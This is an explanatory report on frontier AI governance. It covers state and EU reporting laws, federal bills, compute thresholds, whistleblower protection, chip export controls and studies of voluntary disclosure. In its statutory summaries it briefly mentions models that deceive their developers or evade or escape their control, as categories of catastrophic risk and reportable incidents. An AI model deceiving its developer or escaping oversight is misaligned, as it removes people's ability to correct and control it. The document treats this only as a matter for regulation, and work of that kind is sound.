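# Reporting rules for frontier AI, whistleblower protection for AI staff, and export controls on AI chips: the proposals and the dispute over them

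## The three proposals and who supports them

Governments that want some control over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, without licensing or banning them, keep returning to three measures. They can require the companies that build these systems to report on them, forbid those companies from punishing employees who warn of a danger, and restrict exports of the specialised chips that train and run the systems, above all to China. The first two measures obtain information from companies and their staff, and the third limits who has the hardware. The dispute is mainly American because American companies design the leading chips and build most of the leading models.

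### What each proposal does

A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give a government or the public specified information about an AI model, its risks or an accident involving it. Much of the American debate uses California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as a template (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and developers must report the most serious safety incidents to the state. Such duties are law in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency statutes, but Congress has so far passed none.

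Whistleblower protection covers information that a company leaves out of its reports or does not yet know it should report. An engineer who sees a test result suppressed can take it to a regulator, and the law forbids her employer to fire or otherwise punish her for doing so. The California legislature treated reporting and whistleblower protection as a pair, calling whistleblower protections and public information "key instruments to increase transparency" in its findings in SB 53. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers in California, while the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

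Unlike the other two proposals, export controls regulate the sale of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips sellers need a licence to export, and to whom. Federal rules already bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Congress is considering adding tighter limits to the annual defence bill.

### Frontier models and training compute

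A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a court to apply, so legislators set numerical thresholds instead. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk".

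Both laws count training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, and warn against confusing it with the computer's speed. They give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that pace, one chip would need about ten thousand years to reach California's threshold, which is why developers train on thousands of chips at once.

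For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

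The European Commission (2025) offers this formula to developers who need to know whether they fall under the AI Act. In one of its examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, far below either threshold. By the same formula, a model with one trillion parameters would cross the 10^26 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The rule fits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, researchers count only the active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does.

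A developer can also calculate the number of operations that went into a model from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. For Nvidia's H100, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in just under four months. This arithmetic connects the reporting laws to the chip controls, because reporting thresholds are set in operations and export controls limit the chips that could perform them.

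Definitions of the total differ somewhat. California counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission also counts computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only the original run, partly because fine-tuning then usually added around 1%.

Legislatures count training operations instead of measuring what a model can do mostly because they need a test that a company can apply before the model exists. Heim and Koessler point to the scaling laws, under which a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. Compute is also easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Because compute tracks cost, a compute threshold also keeps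 small firms out of scope. Supporters of SB 53 relied on that last point, and the bill's analysis for the California Legislature includes their statement that companies at the 10^26 level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Under the statute, a state agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, with a preference for tests that are early, simple and open to outside verification.

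*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

### An early agreement across camps

The three proposals have different sets of supporters and opponents, as TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* already showed in October 2024. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote it together while still disagreeing about SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the month before.

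Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure would have developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, though not how they achieved it. A federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Under the second measure, developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Under the third, they would publish redacted versions of their safety cases, the written arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, but no regulator would have to approve them. The fourth measure is whistleblower protection. Ball and Kokotajlo started from the text of the vetoed bill because they had concluded that its provisions "ended up reasonably close to the ideal".

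They left open whether all this should be required by law or voluntary, and they did not mention chips. They agreed that the public could not sensibly decide whether or how to regulate AI without knowing what the companies were building.

Before Ball joined the White House science office in 2025, he and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that statutes should cover large AI developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. By September 2026, Kokotajlo had signed a demand that Congress go well beyond transparency.

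### The main combinations of views

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has backed all three proposals. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which it published in July 2025, calls for developers to disclose their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company helped to pass SB 53, which also contains whistleblower protections, and the later laws in New York and Illinois. On chips, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei now regards the three proposals as a minimum. His essay says that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough" and proposes compulsory third-party testing of the largest models, with a government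 power to block a release.

Those who want strict chip controls but few domestic obligations for AI companies are mostly congressional Republicans. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December 2026 by saying that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Representatives Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, who lead the two House committees most concerned with the issue, were as severe about Nvidia's conduct that week (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

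Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes Republicans as having focused mostly on supporting innovation, with less interest in safeguards. That description of the party doesn't establish what Scott, Mast or Moolenaar think of reporting or whistleblower law, and some Republicans have co-sponsored domestic safety bills.

Some academics who expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, support transparency but have little faith in chip controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They are sceptical of "nonproliferation", a category in which they include export controls on hardware.

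President Donald Trump's administration has preferred voluntary commitments at home and wider chip sales abroad. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, and Trump has spoken of "self-policing". In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

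Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for that decision. That month he told reporters, "We should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). A year later he was still urging Congress not to ban all sales, according to a summary of his written remarks (HeadTopics, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales*, 2026).

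"Open sales" slightly overstates this position. Huang accepts that national security sets some limits, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 against one way Chinese developers rent restricted computing power abroad. The administration is also divided, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio favours tighter controls. Both Huang and Amodei signed the accord, so a signature is weak evidence of anyone's views.

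A last group objects that a company could comply with all three proposals and still release a dangerous model. Twenty organisations, among them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, put this view to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026 in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that also signed. Kokotajlo signed as an individual. The signatories argue that the transparency companies have offered "will continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards". They want the government, not the companies, to set enforceable safety standards. They also ask for compulsory independent audits and for federal law to leave states free to go further. Whistleblower protection appears only near the end of the letter, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", and chip exports do not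 appear.

Some proposals go beyond standards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The *AI 2040 transparency plan* still uses the term disclosure, but extends it to the question of who should have real-time access to data centres, as part of a safety agreement between the United States and China that does not depend on trust.

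The proposals are also moving through Congress separately. Lau and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was revising that bipartisan bill, which would create federal reporting duties, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January, so tighter chip limits could become law before the new Congress has voted on reporting.

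## What reporting laws and bills require of developers

The reporting laws in California and the European Union already apply, and those in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Together, these laws and the rival drafts in Congress include four duties, but most of the laws and drafts omit at least one.

In a training notice, a company tells a government that it is training a large model or is about to. A publication duty requires the company to publish its safety framework, meaning its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each model it releases. The company submits internal-risk reports to a public agency in confidence, and these cover models it uses itself, including unreleased ones. After a serious failure, it must file an incident report within a fixed number of hours or days.

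Federal officials started with the training notice. The states left it out and built their laws on publication, internal-risk reports and incident reports.

### The federal rule that never took effect

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, identify who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and explain how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous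 behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make these demands regular. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the questions BIS sent back. The answers would have gone only to the government.

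President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and BIS never issued a final rule. He could end the duty without Congress because it had not been written into statute. Federal policy has since relied on developers' consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets certain developers voluntarily share models with the government for security testing before release.

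### California's law

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, though it does not have to announce the run. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and bears most of the law's duties.

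Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover defamation by a chatbot or discrimination by a hiring tool.

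A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the capability levels at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers and its defences against theft of the model's weights. The statute lets each company set its own levels and safeguards but requires it to follow them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The text AGORA reproduces does not forbid a company from weakening its framework, provided it does so openly.

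Every frontier developer must also post a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that companies often already publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years.

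The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are the nearest thing in state law to a training notice, because officials can learn about a model from them months before the public sees it. But a company sends them only once it is using the model, and only if it has made an assessment.

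Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents are, broadly, catastrophes, certain deaths or injuries, and cases where a model dangerously deceives its own developer. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in January 2027.

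### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought the act closer to SB 53, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and much of the two laws' wording is now identical.

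The largest difference is in how quickly developers must report incidents. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours. That period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by leaving its internal investigation unfinished.

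New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as providing information after an incident, whereas SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable general power. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's offices and contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more. The company renews it every two years and pays a share of the office's costs, and failing to file can cost it $1,000 a day. The act doesn't require a company to pass a safety test before filing, so this is registration rather than licensing. The statement identifies the company but not its training runs, so it doesn't restore the notice that Biden's order required.

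Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act adopts the 72-hour deadline and a registration scheme with annual renewal. It also requires an audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its publication and framework duties and to assess its internal controls. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report,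 the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

Dunne (2026) writes that the three statutes appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audit. Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

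Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clauses in all three statutes cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under these clauses.

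The statutes in all three states allow a state agency to designate a federal law, rule or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with that instead. A breach of the federal standard would count as a breach of state law. New York would still require copies of the incident reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that includes comparable independent audits.

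### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold than the state laws and no revenue test. It also requires notice tied to training itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. When giving notice, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

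Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act does not specify how many days this allows. Which incidents developers must report is also unsettled, because the duty depends on a single definition, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

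Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it complies with the act. Signatories give their framework to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, and normally submit a full report on each model by the time they release it. They have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They are also generally expected to have outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

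Under this system the regulator sees much more than the public does. The Code calls only for developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California instead requires developers to publish their frameworks and model reports, and reserves only internal-risk summaries and incident reports for officials.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

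| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
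| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million for large developers | Same | Same | None |
| Notice or registration | None | Company registration, renewed every two years | Company registration, renewed every year | Notice within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold |
| Published | Framework and model reports | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed |
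| Confidential | Internal-risk summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also to the Attorney General | AI Office; incidents also to national authorities where appropriate |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
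| Audit | None | None | Annual and independent | No compliance audit; outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Two invented models

The gap between the European and American thresholds is wide enough for a large model to fall into. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, the training takes

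$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of the American one. If the company offers the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, even if it has no revenue at all. In California, New York and Illinois the same model triggers none of the frontier duties.

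A second company trains a model with one trillion parameters on the same data:

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

This model is above both thresholds, so the company's revenue determines its obligations under American state laws. If the company earns $100 million a year, it must post the basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it earns $600 million, it must also publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments, file the quarterly internal reports, register in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, pay for the Illinois audit.

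Design choices can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If the trillion-parameter model used only 200 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the same as the smaller model's, and the state laws would no longer cover it. Training the dense version on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would also bring it just below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

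Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the state threshold, so later training can bring a model up to it. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 operations if it used another 7.6 × 10^25 on such training, more than three times as many as the original run used.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting within 15 days come largely from California. Developers would report incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

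The draft is narrower than state law in some respects and broader in others. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it covers only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a start-up with less could train the trillion-parameter model above and have no obligations under it. The draft also omits the states' category for models that deceive their developers. But an event could count as a critical safety incident even if no one was harmed. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

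Its audit requirement goes further than Illinois's. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate, as well as whether it has complied with the law.

In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls this "federalization" in its table of contents. Roll Call reported that an explanatory document from Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as affected, along with a California law on disclosing training data and part of another California law on watermarks. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

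Laws on how companies deploy or use AI would remain in force, as would laws of general application, but the boundary is uncertain. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably stand, but one that required changes to a model's training might not. Even so, the clause is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

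### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

On 23 July the same six members introduced a formal bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows going first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The full name in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license independent assessors, and the audits a company faced would depend on its revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

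The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a company could seek a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

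States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed this as narrower than the June clause.

Trahan's revised outline of 19 November loosens the clause much further. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), federal law would set a minimum, and states could generally enforce laws that protect people at least as well.

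Companies that had spent $5 billion or more on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates, would face continuous assessment instead of periodic audits. Assessors would judge the company's controls for each category of catastrophic risk. They would work on site with access to internal models and staff, so the regulator would depend much less on what the company chose to report. The company would choose its own assessors at first, subject to independence rules. Commerce would start assigning them once there were enough licensed assessors for a given category. If an assessor found a deficiency and the company's response fell short, Commerce could, after notice and a hearing, order it to act.

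### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic has circulated its own bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the private draft, which builds on a framework the company published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the state laws treat as a small developer.

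Under the draft bill, companies would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, so a warning could reach the government without going through the company.

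The bill gives Commerce less power to block a model than the FRONTIER Act does. Commerce would first have to persuade a federal judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order that the company can then contest. The model would have to pose a near-term danger that meets the familiar thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Baker Botts expects the bill to override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

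Much less is known about the Senate's version. John Thune, the majority leader until January, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the talks. Two Senate aides told Reuters that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, though the report didn't specify to what extent.

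The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts. A duty of care would also change the purpose of the reports. A company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or follow its framework. Under a duty of care, that framework could become evidence that the company's precautions were inadequate.

### California's plans for a second law

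On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations for new AI safety legislation, which it presented as a way to close a federal oversight "gap". Varona (2026) reported that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Mandatory standards would go further than SB 53, which lets each company write its own.

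In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

Whether California may pass such a law depends on which federal proposal becomes law. The June draft would suspend state rules on model development for three years, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar new state obligations on catastrophic risk. Trahan's November outline would generally let California enforce a stricter law.

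## The arguments for and against mandatory reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting point out that AI companies know more about their models than the government does. A company that trains a frontier model knows what the model can do, which safety tests it failed and how the company's own staff use it, while officials and legislators mostly know what the company has chosen to publish.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue for reporting at length in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The group of ten includes Heim and researchers at Google DeepMind, so some people inside AI companies also make this argument. They expect that other developers will learn from reported failures and change their own precautions, that companies will take more care because someone outside will check their claims, and that officials will hear of new dangers while they can still respond.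 Officials could, for instance, ask for more tests of a model that has shown unexpected skill in biology. As an example of regulators caught unprepared, Kolt and colleagues cite the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models.

Under their scheme, only governments would receive details of current and planned training runs. Test results, safeguards and incidents would also be shared with independent experts and with other developers that file reports themselves. Companies would report near misses too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports of harm in 2024 but did not track near misses. California adopted only part of this design. Its incident reports go to state officials, and rival developers will see only the anonymised yearly summary.

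The gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know is widest for models the company has not released. A system card normally appears when a model goes on sale, but the company can use the model internally for months before that. The Associated Press describes current frontier models as writing their own internal code. The risk that a model evades its developer's control, or that a thief copies its weights, begins as soon as the weights exist. Customers and outside researchers can't press for better safeguards on a model they have never seen, so California requires confidential summaries of the risk from internal use.

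Supporters also see reports as evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A reporting duty is easier to reverse than a technical standard if it proves to be a mistake. Several contributors to that study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the reports, so some of them now have a stake in how the law works.

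Finally, supporters say reporting costs little compared with training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments, so the true cost of such a model is higher.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

If companies already published what the public needs, a legal duty would add only paperwork. Two studies have measured how much they publish.

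Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on all 30, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

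Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds, so the average can't exceed about 21%.

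These scores measure public evidence, and a company could keep a promise without publishing proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and that a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements quiet. Some credit was also too easy to earn, since companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for watermarking. The study does establish that in nearly half of the cases an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept its word, since the White House had set up no way to check. This falls short of showing that companies broke their word.

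*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what the model is like and how people use it. The team asked companies to submit their own reports, and gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

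Part of that fall comes from changes in how the index measures companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them harder to meet, and added companies that had never taken part. Scores had risen in 2024 partly because the team began inviting companies to submit unpublished information. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025.

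The index also covers more than the reporting laws do. Twelve of its indicators concern how a company acquired its training data, on which SB 53 imposes no duty, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly. The index's finding on safety tests is more relevant. Most companies published some tests, but seldom with enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

The two studies support the claim that voluntary disclosure is uneven, and give weaker support to the claim that it is shrinking. They are not fully independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Neither can show how much a legal duty would improve disclosure. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index, but that may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

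### Whether compute thresholds pick the right models

A reporting law is useful only if it covers the models that matter. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the present compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number. Toxic output and leaks of private data occur in models far below either threshold. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

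Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, she found that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

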